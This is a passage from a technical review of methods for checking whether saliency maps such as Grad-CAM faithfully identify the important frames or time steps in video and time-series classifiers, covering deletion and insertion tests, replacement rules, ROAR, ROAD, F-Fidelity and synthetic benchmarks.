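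Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was performing from recordings that ended with a period of rest. More than 70% of the LSTM's most salient values came from the rest period, even though networks trained on that period alone did no better than chance. Removing the values that the LSTM's own saliency map ranked highest lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the values picked by the map of a modified network, which had a more direct connection to early time steps, lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The original LSTM was therefore using evidence that its own map did not highlight.

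These experiments used plain gradients. Grad-CAM on features that feed a recurrent layer uses gradients that pass through the same chain, so separate weights for each time step would fade in the same way. The check is particularly relevant to the convolutional LSTM of Mänttäri and colleagues, which combined a recurrent layer with this kind of weighting. Löffler and colleagues found that no method they tried worked reliably on a bidirectional LSTM.

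### 3D convolutional networks and transformers

For 3D convolutional networks, the evidence is more indirect and concerns padding at the ends of the clip. *Tools for Extracting Spatio-Temporal Patterns in Meteorological Image Sequences* (2022) warns that repeated convolutions may weaken patterns involving the first and last images, a problem in forecasting, where the latest image often matters most. *Continual 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-time Processing of Videos* (2021) also describes a risk that frames at the border "wash away". Neither paper measures the effect on saliency maps.

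A small calculation shows how such an effect could arise. Take eight identical frames, each with the value 1, and three layers that average each position with its two neighbours, using zeros beyond the ends. The output is

0.48, 0.81, 0.96, 1, 1, 0.96, 0.81, 0.48

With average pooling and a linear layer on top, Grad-CAM would show a peak in the middle of a clip even if nothing happens in it. A filter that subtracts the previous frame from the current one would instead output 1 at the first frame, where the previous "frame" is padding, and 0 everywhere else. Whether the bias favors the middle or an edge of the clip therefore depends on the trained filters.

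Feeding the network a blank clip would reveal a peak that comes from the network's design. *Mind the Pad* (2020) used an all-zero input in this way on image networks, to reveal lines that padding creates at fixed places in the feature maps. Repeating one real frame throughout the clip would be a similar test with more natural content.

A peak at a consistent position can reflect the content of the clips rather than a bias in the network. *Play Fair* (2020) scored frames by their average contribution to a video model's output over many subsequences of the clip, without using gradients. Middle frames scored higher on average than those at the edges, as one would expect if people start filming a little before an action and stop a little after it. But some classes broke the pattern in ways that made sense. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, because they rule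 out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again.

Transformers have no running state that decays from frame to frame, but processing order can still matter if each token can use only earlier ones. *Causality Matters* (2025) studied a language model that answers questions about videos. Reversing the frames inverted the pattern of which frames affected the answer, even when the position labels were reversed too. The paper attributes this to the one-way flow of information between tokens. It did not test Grad-CAM, and many video classifiers let information flow in both directions.

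Playing the clip backwards is also a way to check any network. A peak that comes from the content should move with its frame, so one that stays at the same position may come from the network's design. The test works best for actions that look similar in both directions, since reversing "opening a door" changes the correct answer. Starting the clip a few frames later avoids that problem, provided the action still fits in the clip.

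### Smooth curves

A detector may depend on a glitch that lasts a single frame, and a faithful saliency map would then have a sharp spike. A smooth curve can come from the plotting, as when a program interpolates 16 points from two values. Even so, people often trust a saliency map more when it changes smoothly from frame to frame. Uchiyama and colleagues, for example, present smooth variation over time as a strength of their method.

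*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (Noh and Chan, 2026) measured how steady Grad-CAM maps were for networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. Its metrics included the correlation between consecutive maps, the movement of each map's centre and the overlap of the brightest regions. One network processed every frame separately, yet its consecutive maps correlated at 0.991, and its maps ten frames apart correlated at 0.890. The simplest explanation is that neighbouring ultrasound frames look alike.

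The result also depended heavily on the layer. In a network with a recurrent layer, the correlation between neighbouring frames was 0.179 just before that layer, 0.309 just after it and 0.997 near the output. Noh and Chan conclude that they can't tell from their metrics whether a changing map reflects real changes in the network's features or an unstable explanation.

In their VideoMamba experiments, Trędowicz and colleagues measured contiguity, the share of a map's highest-scoring cells that have another high-scoring cell next to them. Layer-CAM scored 0.72 to 0.77 and READ scored 0.86 to 0.90. A fixed centre map, which is the same for every clip, network and class, scored 1.00.

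## How do researchers test highlighted frames by removing them?

To test whether a decision depends on the highlighted frames, researchers remove those frames and run the network again. Randomised weights and noise clips can't show this dependence, though they can expose a peak that comes from the network's design. The two standard versions of the removal test are *deletion* and *insertion*.

### Deletion and insertion

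A deletion test on one clip works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact clip and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the frames by their scores in the time profile, highest first.
3. Replace the top frame with something uninformative, such as a black frame, and record the probability of the same class.
4. Replace the next frame as well, and continue until none of the original frames is left.
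5. Plot the probability against the fraction of frames removed and calculate the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area is small. An insertion test starts with every frame replaced and restores the frames in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

Here is a deletion test on a clip of four frames:

| Frames removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
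|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For the saliency order, the four segments have average heights of 0.65, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, so the area is their mean, 0.35.

That number means little without the result for a random order, because a classifier that fails as soon as any frame turns black would give a small area for every ranking, including a useless one. The gap of 0.21 between the two areas is the evidence for the saliency map. In practice, the control should average over many random orders.

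Restoring the two top-ranked frames of this clip produces the same input as deleting the two lowest-ranked ones, so an insertion curve read backwards is the curve for deleting the least important frames first. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses a *degradation score*, which is the average height of the least-important-first curve minus that of the most-important-first curve. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random ranking should score about zero. If the test removes the whole input, the score equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, which Trędowicz and colleagues used for VideoMamba.

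Wijayasingha ran insertion tests on four video classifiers and included both Grad-CAM and a random order:

| Network | Dataset | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18 | UCF101 | 0.737 | 0.657 |
| R3D-18 | UCF101 | 0.543 | 0.556 |
| V-JEPA 2 (transformer) | Something-Something v2 | 0.511 | 0.572 |
| TimeSformer (transformer) | Something-Something v2 | 0.410 | 0.460 |

Grad-CAM beat the random order on only one network. Time resolution may explain the difference between the two convolutional networks, since the standard MC3 keeps the full time axis and the standard R3D does not. But one pair of networks is too little evidence to confirm this, and resolution alone would not explain why Grad-CAM did worse than the random order on the transformers.

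### What takes the place of a removed frame?

Most video classifiers need a fixed number of frames, so researchers must replace any frames they remove. Each replacement method removes different information and introduces different artefacts.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame (zeros) | Appearance and motion | A flash, with a cut on each side |
| Mean of the clip's frames | Motion and brief details, but not a static background | A ghostly average image |
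| Blurred frame | Fine detail, but not the motion of large shapes | A sudden loss of focus |
| Noise | Appearance and motion | Flicker and unnatural texture |
| Copy of the nearest remaining frame | Motion, and anything visible only in the removed frame | A freeze followed by a jump |
| Forward-fill (copy of the last remaining frame) | The same | A freeze that prolongs whatever came before |
| Frame from another video | Appearance and motion | Cuts, and possibly evidence for another class |
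| No replacement (dropping the frame's tokens) | Appearance and motion | A shorter sequence with a gap in time |

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, replace each removed frame with a copy of the nearest remaining one to remove motion while preserving appearance. They argue that black or average frames look too unlike the training data, that shuffling frames creates false movements, and that blending frames leaves ghosts. Copying turns the clip into blocks of identical frames, but the jump from one block to the next can still show the direction of an action, as in Wijayasingha's two-frame example of a camera approaching an object.

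Copying also cannot replace the last original frame, because no other frame is left to copy. The test has to stop at a still image, with that one frame repeated throughout the clip, or switch to a different replacement rule.

Wijayasingha measured how much five rules change a classifier's output. The figures below are distances between the class probabilities for the original and altered clips (Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 10,000).

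| Replacement | UCF101, MC3-18 | Something-Something v2, V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Mean of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |

Wijayasingha prefers copying because it produces small changes in the output. Those small changes suggest that copies disturb the network less, but they may also occur because copies remove less evidence. If frames 7 and 8 both show a racket hitting a ball, replacing frame 8 with frame 7 removes almost no evidence. Wijayasingha rejects software that generates missing frames for a similar reason, since it might reconstruct the information the test was supposed to remove.

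Dropping a frame avoids having to choose something to replace it, but the network must accept shorter inputs. A transformer can often process a subset of its tokens, although it may not have been trained to handle the gaps. *Play Fair* allowed for shorter inputs by building a model that accepts clips of several lengths, but Wijayasingha points out that the resulting frame scores explain that modified model rather than the original.

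### When zero is evidence

Replacing values in a time series with zeros may make it resemble one of the classes. Suppose a classifier distinguishes an idle machine, whose vibration signal stays close to zero, from a running one. An idle recording still looks idle after the replacement, so its score barely changes whichever time steps are replaced first, and even a perfect saliency map fails the test. In a running recording, the zeros remove evidence of running and also add evidence of idling, so the score may drop further than it would from the removal alone.

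Other constants can have the same effect. Every series in the standard benchmarks that Baer and colleagues used has a mean of 0, so replacing values with zeros is the same as replacing them with the average. Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn to associate particular replacement values with particular classes.

Their results on FordB, a benchmark with two classes, are consistent with this. None of the six replacement rules they tried, which included zeros, noise and local averages, had much effect on one of the classes. For one network, with zeros as the replacement and an occlusion-based saliency method, the mean degradation score was 0.103. Their figures imply scores of about 0.19 for one class and 0.015 for the other, so the mean is misleading for both. They propose subtracting half the gap between the classes from the mean, which lowers the score here to 0.015.

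Baer and colleagues also tried constants from −2 to 2. A value of 0.5 often worked best on FordB, while negative values generally gave poor results once the researchers accounted for class differences. An auditor can't know the best constant in advance, so it makes sense to try several rules and report each class separately.

Noise is a reasonable alternative when its distribution matches the background. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) could match it exactly because they generated their own series by adding a pattern to random noise. For a real recording, researchers would have to estimate what the signal looks like when nothing is happening.

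### Redundant frames and frames that work together

The two detectors described earlier also show how deletion and insertion can disagree. Suppose each receives four frames, with an event visible in frames 2 and 3. The "either" detector outputs 1 if frame 2 or frame 3 shows the event, and the "both" detector outputs 1 only if both do. Removing a frame replaces it with a blank one.

| Test | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
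|---|---|---|
| Delete frame 2 or frame 3 alone | Score stays at 1, so neither frame seems to matter | Score falls to 0, so each frame seems to matter |
| Restore frame 2 or frame 3 alone | Score rises to 1, so each frame seems to matter | Score stays at 0, so neither frame seems to matter |
| Delete frames 2 and 3 together | 0 | 0 |
| Restore frames 2 and 3 together | 1 | 1 |

Deleting single frames is misleading when frames are redundant, as neighbouring video frames often are. If the detector needs a combination of frames, restoring them one at a time is also misleading.

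Deleting frames cumulatively helps because the test eventually removes frames 2 and 3 together. But a bad ranking can still score well on one test. The table compares a correct ranking, which puts frames 2 and 3 first, with one that puts frame 3 last.

| Detector | Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
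| "Either" | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| "Either" | average of all orders | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "Both" | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| "Both" | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "Both" | average of all orders | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For the "either" detector, the wrong ranking gets a perfect score on insertion, because restoring frame 2 is enough to trigger a detection, but a lower score on deletion. The results are reversed for the "both" detector, because removing frame 2 is enough to prevent a detection but restoring it alone doesn't trigger one. Researchers who run only one of the tests can therefore miss an important frame.

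Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area reveals the wrong ranking in both cases. For the correct ranking, however, the difference is 0.5 for both detectors, so it doesn't show whether the frames are redundant or work together. It is better to report both areas and their random controls.

The replacement rule can also make equally important frames look unequal. When forward-fill is used to test the "both" detector, removing frame 3 replaces it with a copy of frame 2, which shows the event, so the score stays at 1. Removing frame 2 replaces it with a copy of frame 1, which does not show the event, so the score falls to 0. Only frame 2 appears to matter, although the detector treats the two frames alike. Forward-fill alone can therefore make the start of a long event look more important than the rest.

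### Are altered clips a fair test?

Training data rarely contains black frames in the middle of an action. If blacking out a frame lowers the score, the cause may be the missing evidence or the network's reaction to a strange input. This is the *out-of-distribution* objection. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report that a simple removal test sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

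#### Retraining: ROAR

*Remove and Retrain* (ROAR), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), trains a new network on the altered inputs so that they are familiar to it. To alter the inputs, the evaluator ranks the parts of every example with the saliency method under test and replaces a chosen fraction of the highest-ranked parts with a fixed value. If the new network is much less accurate, the saliency method found information that matters for the task. The evaluator repeats this for several fractions and trains five networks for each method and fraction because training runs vary.

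The test takes a lot of computation because it requires training many networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels, with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, because running the test on ImageNet was not feasible. The test would be even harder to run on video networks, which usually take longer to train than image networks of similar size.

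ROAR gave surprising results on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). When integrated gradients or two other methods chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, but its smooth maps may partly explain its score. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, that method scored similarly to Grad-CAM.

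A more basic problem for auditing is that ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, which may use different evidence from the original. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's results show more about whether a method finds the dataset's key features than about a particular model.

A speech detector might recognise genuine recordings by their opening silence, in which case a faithful time profile would peak there. ROAR would remove that silence from the training data and train a new detector. If the new detector learned to recognise the voice instead, its accuracy would hardly fall, and the time profile would look wrong even though it was right about the original detector. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

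#### Less visible replacement: ROAD

Retraining introduces another problem, because the network can learn from which frames are missing. Suppose a saliency method highlights the middle of every "clapping" clip and the end of every "waving" clip. Removing those frames leaves a gap in the middle of the clapping clips and at the end of the waving clips. A new network can use the gaps alone to tell the actions apart, so its accuracy stays high and the saliency method looks worse than it is.

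*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this leak on images. When a fixed average colour filled the gaps, the mask alone contained almost as much information about the class as the whole altered image. The paper's remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), uses *noisy linear imputation*. This estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the network can't easily detect where pixels are missing.

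ROAD also avoids retraining, so it takes much less compute than ROAR and tests the original network. But the neighbours it uses to estimate removed values may contain the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. This is a bigger concern in video, where an estimate of frame 8 from frames 7 and 9 may be close to the real frame 8.

#### Fine-tuning on masked inputs: F-Fidelity

As a compromise, Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, which trains a copy of the network a little further on examples with random parts missing. The masks don't depend on any saliency method, so they can't leak information about the explanations. One round of fine-tuning is enough for all the saliency methods being compared.

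The test then removes a random selection of the highly ranked parts, never exceeding the fraction of the input removed in fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 10% of a series with 100 time steps, and a saliency map highlights 40 steps. Removing half of the highlighted steps would take out 20, but the cap limits the test to 10. The test repeats the random selection and averages the results.

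To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to saliency maps and assumed that noisier maps are worse. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the maps matched this expected order, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact reverse.

| Data and saliency method | What the test removes | Simple removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | most important parts | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
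| Tiny-ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | most important parts | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, integrated gradients | most important parts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, integrated gradients | least important parts | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-100, simple removal and ROAR gave better scores to the noisier Grad-CAM maps, possibly because noise scatters the missing pixels across the picture, and scattered holes may do more damage than a solid patch of the same size. F-Fidelity did better on both image datasets, but it only partly recovered the order on CIFAR-100. On PAM, a dataset of human activity recordings, all three tests recovered the overall order perfectly.

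The comparison assumes that the original Grad-CAM maps were good. If a map is no better than random, adding noise doesn't make it worse, and there is no correct order to recover.

F-Fidelity also tests a modified network. Training the "both" detector further on clips with random frames missing but the labels unchanged could turn it into an "either" detector that responds to a single visible frame. The cap also brings back the redundancy problem, because a 10% limit lets the test remove only one frame from a 16-frame clip.

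Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how much accuracy falls when random parts of the input are missing. In their experiments, the text classifiers lost little accuracy, and simple removal worked about as well as F-Fidelity. Image and time-series networks were more sensitive to missing input.

### Single time steps or whole segments?

Researchers can remove individual time steps or a continuous segment from a time series. Löffler and colleagues compared both on six datasets with two kinds of convolutional network. Their single-step test replaces the highest-ranked time steps, wherever they are, with average values from the dataset and tracks the class probability as more are replaced. Their segment test replaces a continuous segment around the highest-ranked step and records the drop in probability.

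Grad-CAM was among the best of nine methods on the single-step test but did relatively poorly on the segment test. Löffler and colleagues suggest that important features in many time series don't form a single cluster. If so, removing one segment leaves evidence elsewhere, and the classifier behaves like the "either" detector. The single-step test can remove evidence from several places.

They also warn that each test favours saliency maps that suit its way of removing data. A method that highlights one compact block has an advantage on the segment test, whether or not the network uses the whole block. They recommend the single-step test when it is unclear which test suits the data. But for one network on FordB, random maps scored 0.57 on the single-step test, high enough that they questioned whether the other methods' scores were reliable. Replacing isolated steps can put sudden spikes into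 a smooth signal, and a network may react to those spikes.

How a network was trained also affects the result. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, makes a network less likely to rely on a few features. Löffler and colleagues found that a small amount of dropout gave better single-step scores than *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. Weight decay tended to give better segment scores on the two Ford datasets. On FordA, these networks' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other for most settings. A saliency method can therefore seem to improve because training changed how the network spreads its evidence.

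### Does insertion reward larger masks?

Some explanation methods select a set of frames or pixels, called a *mask*, instead of ranking them all. Vasu and colleagues, whose own method produces small masks, prove that insertion tends to give larger masks better scores.

The proof compares two masks that cover fractions a₁ and a₂ of the clip, where the larger mask contains the smaller one. Both insertion curves are identical until the test has restored everything in the smaller mask. After that, the proof assumes that the smaller mask's curve stays flat until the clip is complete, while the larger mask's curve keeps rising with a slope of at least σ. The gap between them contains a triangle, so

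insertion area of larger mask − insertion area of smaller mask ≥ ½ σ (a₂ − a₁)²

If the masks cover 20% and 60% of the clip and σ is 0.5, the larger mask gains at least 0.04. Under similar assumptions, the deletion areas are equal if removing the smaller mask lowers the score to its minimum.

Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. The assumptions require the larger mask's extra parts to raise that mask's curve but add nothing when the smaller mask's test restores them later. If those parts do contain useful evidence, some of the larger mask's advantage is arguably justified.

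Vasu and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment without these assumptions. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed share of the positions from the top of a gradient-based ranking and choosing the rest at random. They then increased the mask size from 5% to 60% of the clip.

| Share from the gradient ranking | Insertion area, 5% mask | Insertion area, 60% mask | Deletion area, 5% mask | Deletion area, 60% mask |
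|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Larger masks scored much better on insertion but only slightly better on deletion (where lower values are better), so deletion is less sensitive to mask size.

A similar problem affects tests on language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, so the model's output changes less. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises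 the expected share of words kept from 37% to 53%. For video, the simplest equivalent is to keep the same number of frames for every method.

The size effect doesn't apply in the same form to Grad-CAM, which usually gives a continuous range of scores. But Grad-CAM scores can still contain many ties, because the ReLU can set many frames to zero and "nearest" interpolation gives whole runs of frames the same score. Many sorting functions leave tied frames in their original order. If the event is in the first of eight tied frames, that frame is removed first of the eight only because of the sorting rule, and the test overstates how well Grad-CAM located the event. Averaging the test over random orders of the tied frames removes this advantage.

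## Does saliency find the right time steps when the answer is known?

On artificial data, saliency methods find the right time steps more reliably than the right sensors, but their success depends heavily on the network. Researchers build this data by choosing which moments carry the class, then train a network on it and check whether its saliency maps highlight those moments. Removal tests on real data have no known answer to check against. Most of the results are for methods other than Grad-CAM, because the main time-series benchmarks left it out.

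### Planting the evidence

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, turns the usual recipe into a software package. Each series is the sum of a background and a pattern:

x(t) = n(t) + f(t)

The background n might be random noise. The pattern f depends on the class and is zero outside a chosen window. In Baer's example, a series has 100 time steps of noise, and a randomly placed 30-step window contains a smooth bump for one class or a burst of oscillation for the other. The program records the window, so a researcher can measure how well a saliency map overlaps with it.

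The result depends on how one measures overlap. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside the window containing the pattern. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring steps that lie inside the window, where *k* is the number of steps in the window. If the map is (1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1) and the window is steps 3 and 4, rank accuracy is 100% but mass accuracy is 50%.

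Both are localisation scores, but the marked region comes from how the data was built, not from a person's expectations. Baer states the assumption that links these scores to faithfulness, which is that an accurate network probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes.

A network may use only part of the known pattern. Suppose one class contains a raised plateau and the other doesn't. The network could recognise the plateau from its rising edge alone, and a faithful map would then highlight only that edge. That map would score poorly on a metric that rewards highlighting the whole plateau.

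The network may also use an unintended cue. Suppose each series has 150 steps of noise with a plateau of height 2, which lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Researchers often rescale each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The longer plateau raises the mean more, so rescaling pushes the rest of the series further down. The background averages about −0.31 in one class and −0.57 in the other. If a network used this difference, a faithful map would highlight steps outside the plateau.

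### How to check that the network uses the pattern

Moving the pattern to a random position in every series prevents the network from learning the position instead of the pattern itself. A researcher can also train a second network on short stretches cut from outside the pattern's window. If that network beats chance, the classes also differ in the background.

These checks concern the data, but Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that produced the label from those that influence the model, and treat the features that influence the model as the correct answer. They identify these features by removing parts of the input and measuring how much the output falls.

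This removal is much cleaner on artificial data than on real recordings. If a series is the sum of a background and a pattern, subtracting the pattern leaves exactly the original background, so the researcher does not have to invent a replacement. The researcher can also subtract the pattern a few steps at a time to see which part the network's decision depends on. Because parts of the pattern may be redundant, the test should also remove them in combination.

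Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the idea to images, tables and time series and reported significant limitations in nine widely used methods. They focused on methods that treat the model as a black box, which excludes Grad-CAM.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, extended the artificial series from their earlier work on fading saliency in LSTMs. Each example is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features, where a feature is one measured variable, such as a sensor. The background comes from one of seven random processes. In most datasets, the researchers added 1 to certain cells of the grid for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Ten layouts determined which cells carried the class, for a total of 70 datasets:

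- In the "box" layouts, the evidence fills a block that stays in the middle or moves between examples. It covers more than 35% of the grid in the standard version and less than 10% in the small one.
- In "rare time", most features carry evidence, but only during a short stretch. In "rare feature", a few features carry it at most time steps. Both cover less than 5% of the grid.
- In the "positional" layouts, the class depends on where the evidence is, not on its value.

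They also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating one axis of each image as time.

The networks were an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with more direct access to early time steps, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. The main results cover only networks that classified more than 95% of examples correctly, so failure to learn the task can't explain a poor map.

The benchmark compared ten saliency methods with random scores but did not include Grad-CAM. Six of the methods use gradients or similar backward passes: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP. Three others remove or shuffle parts of the input, and the last estimates Shapley values by sampling.

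#### Precision and recall

*Precision* is usually the share of highlighted cells that carry evidence, and *recall* is the share of cells with evidence that the map highlights. Ismail and colleagues weight both by saliency. Suppose the two cells with evidence score 6 and 1, one other cell scores 2, and the map highlights the top two cells. The weighted precision is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75 and the weighted recall is 6/(6 + 1) = 0.86, although the map highlights only one of the two cells with evidence. A cell with evidence that scores zero doesn't lower the weighted recall, so a high value doesn't mean that the map covers the pattern.

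They also ran a removal test, in which they replaced the cells holding a given percentage of the total saliency with values from the original background distribution and then measured the network's accuracy. The table shows the TCN's results, each given as the area under a curve over the different amounts removed. Higher precision and recall are better, while lower accuracy means the map highlighted cells the network relied on.

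| Method | Middle box: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Moving box: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| Gradient with temporal saliency rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

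None of these maps is precise. In the standard box layouts, more than a third of the grid carries evidence, so a precision of 0.3 to 0.4 is unimpressive. On the moving box, removing the cells that plain gradients ranked highest hardly affected the network.

Across the benchmark, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of saliency method. For the ordinary LSTM, removing highlighted cells had about the same effect as removing random ones.

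#### The right time but the wrong feature

The maps located evidence better in time than across features. When a time step contained evidence, they tended to highlight almost every feature at that step, including those that were only noise. In the "rare time" layout, for example, the methods identified the right steps but not which features mattered within them.

The problem seems to come from combining the time and feature axes. The maps were easy to interpret when Ismail and colleagues gave the TCN an MNIST digit as one feature over 784 time steps, but much harder to read when they gave it the same digit as 28 features over 28 steps. They leave the mathematical cause as an open question.

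This is encouraging for time profiles, which don't need to distinguish between features. But the evidence is only indirect for Grad-CAM, which works from a hidden layer and may average gradients over time. It could therefore make timing errors that the tested methods avoid.

#### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed *temporal saliency rescaling* (TSR) to separate the two axes. It works on top of an existing saliency method:

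1. Compute the ordinary saliency map R(x).
2. Set all features at time step t to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the time score of step t. Repeat this for every step.
3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same with one feature at a time to get feature scores.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

TSR improved every measure in the table. On the moving box, it raised the precision of plain gradients from 0.229 to 0.326. Ismail and colleagues found clear visual improvements for most of the other methods, but not for SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP.

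The drawback is the extra computation. With 50 time steps and 50 features, running step 3 on a tenth of the time steps takes about 300 maps instead of one. A faster version scores each time step and each feature only once, which takes 100 maps.

TSR also has a weakness, which the capped forgery detector shows. TSR measures changes in the *map* rather than in the *score*. In clip A, with evidence of 2 and 0, the score has reached its cap, so the plain gradients are zero and the map is blank. TSR repairs the map. Setting frame 1 to zero brings the score below the cap and the gradients become 1 and 1, so frame 1 gets a time score of 2. Setting frame 2 to zero changes nothing, so frame 2 gets 0.

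TSR with plain gradients works only if setting a time step to zero changes the gradients. In clip B, which has evidence of 0.8 in frame 1 and 0 in frame 2, both gradients are 1 before and after frame 1 is set to zero. Frame 1 therefore gets a time score of 0, although the decision depends on it. In clip C, which has evidence of 2 in both frames, setting either frame to zero leaves the score at its cap, so the map stays blank.

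### Later benchmarks

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022; journal version 2023), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues criticised the 2020 benchmark for assuming that a network uses all the planted evidence and nothing else. They also objected that a network could solve many of the benchmark's tasks from a simple property such as the average value, without learning any pattern over time.

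Each example in their own dataset has six signals of 500 time steps. Two of the signals, chosen at random, each contain a 100-step wave with a frequency between 10 and 50. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. Other signals may contain square waves as distractions.

This design makes the network combine two pieces of evidence, but not in every example. If one frequency is 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever the other is. If one frequency is 10, the sum is below 60 for 40 of the 41 possible values of the other. A network could classify these examples from one wave alone, so the planted windows are still not a perfect ground truth for which time steps it used.

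Turbé and colleagues therefore scored the maps by removal instead of overlap. During training, they replaced random blocks of each series, up to 80% of the total, with noise so the network would be used to the noise in the test. As with F-Fidelity, this may change what the network relies on. The table shows the area under the curve of the relative drop in class probability on the artificial data, where higher is better.

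| Network | Shapley value sampling | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional network | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| Transformer | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling did best or tied for best on all three networks, but it was the slowest of the six methods. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple model, performed close to random. The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM or CAM.

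Turbé and colleagues also found that the size of a time step's saliency score was a poor guide to how much the step affected the prediction. A step with 10% of the total saliency didn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction, although it probably mattered more than a step with 5%. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), a follow-up, examines how drops in the classifier's score vary between examples. This is useful because an average drop of 50% could mean that every series lost half its score or that half of them lost all of it.

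#### Does rescaling help on other data?

For *XTSC-Bench* (2023), Höllig, Thoma and Grimm built 60 datasets with one signal and 60 with several, following the 2020 recipe. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on each and kept the networks with more than 90% accuracy. They measured how much the maps overlapped with the planted evidence, how well the scores tracked changes in the output, how stable the maps were under small input changes, and how many features the maps highlighted.

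They tested plain gradients, Gradient SHAP, SmoothGrad and occlusion, each with and without TSR, along with three methods designed for time series. Overlap was better with one signal than with several. The original methods had slightly better rank accuracy without TSR. On single signals, TSR improved mass accuracy for plain gradients but worsened it for Gradient SHAP. No method was best overall. The improvement from TSR reported in 2020 therefore doesn't carry over to every method or measure.

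XTSC-Bench did not test Grad-CAM either. One of its tables lists Grad-CAM among the methods in Ismail and colleagues' 2020 benchmark, but their own list doesn't include it.

#### Moving the same evidence

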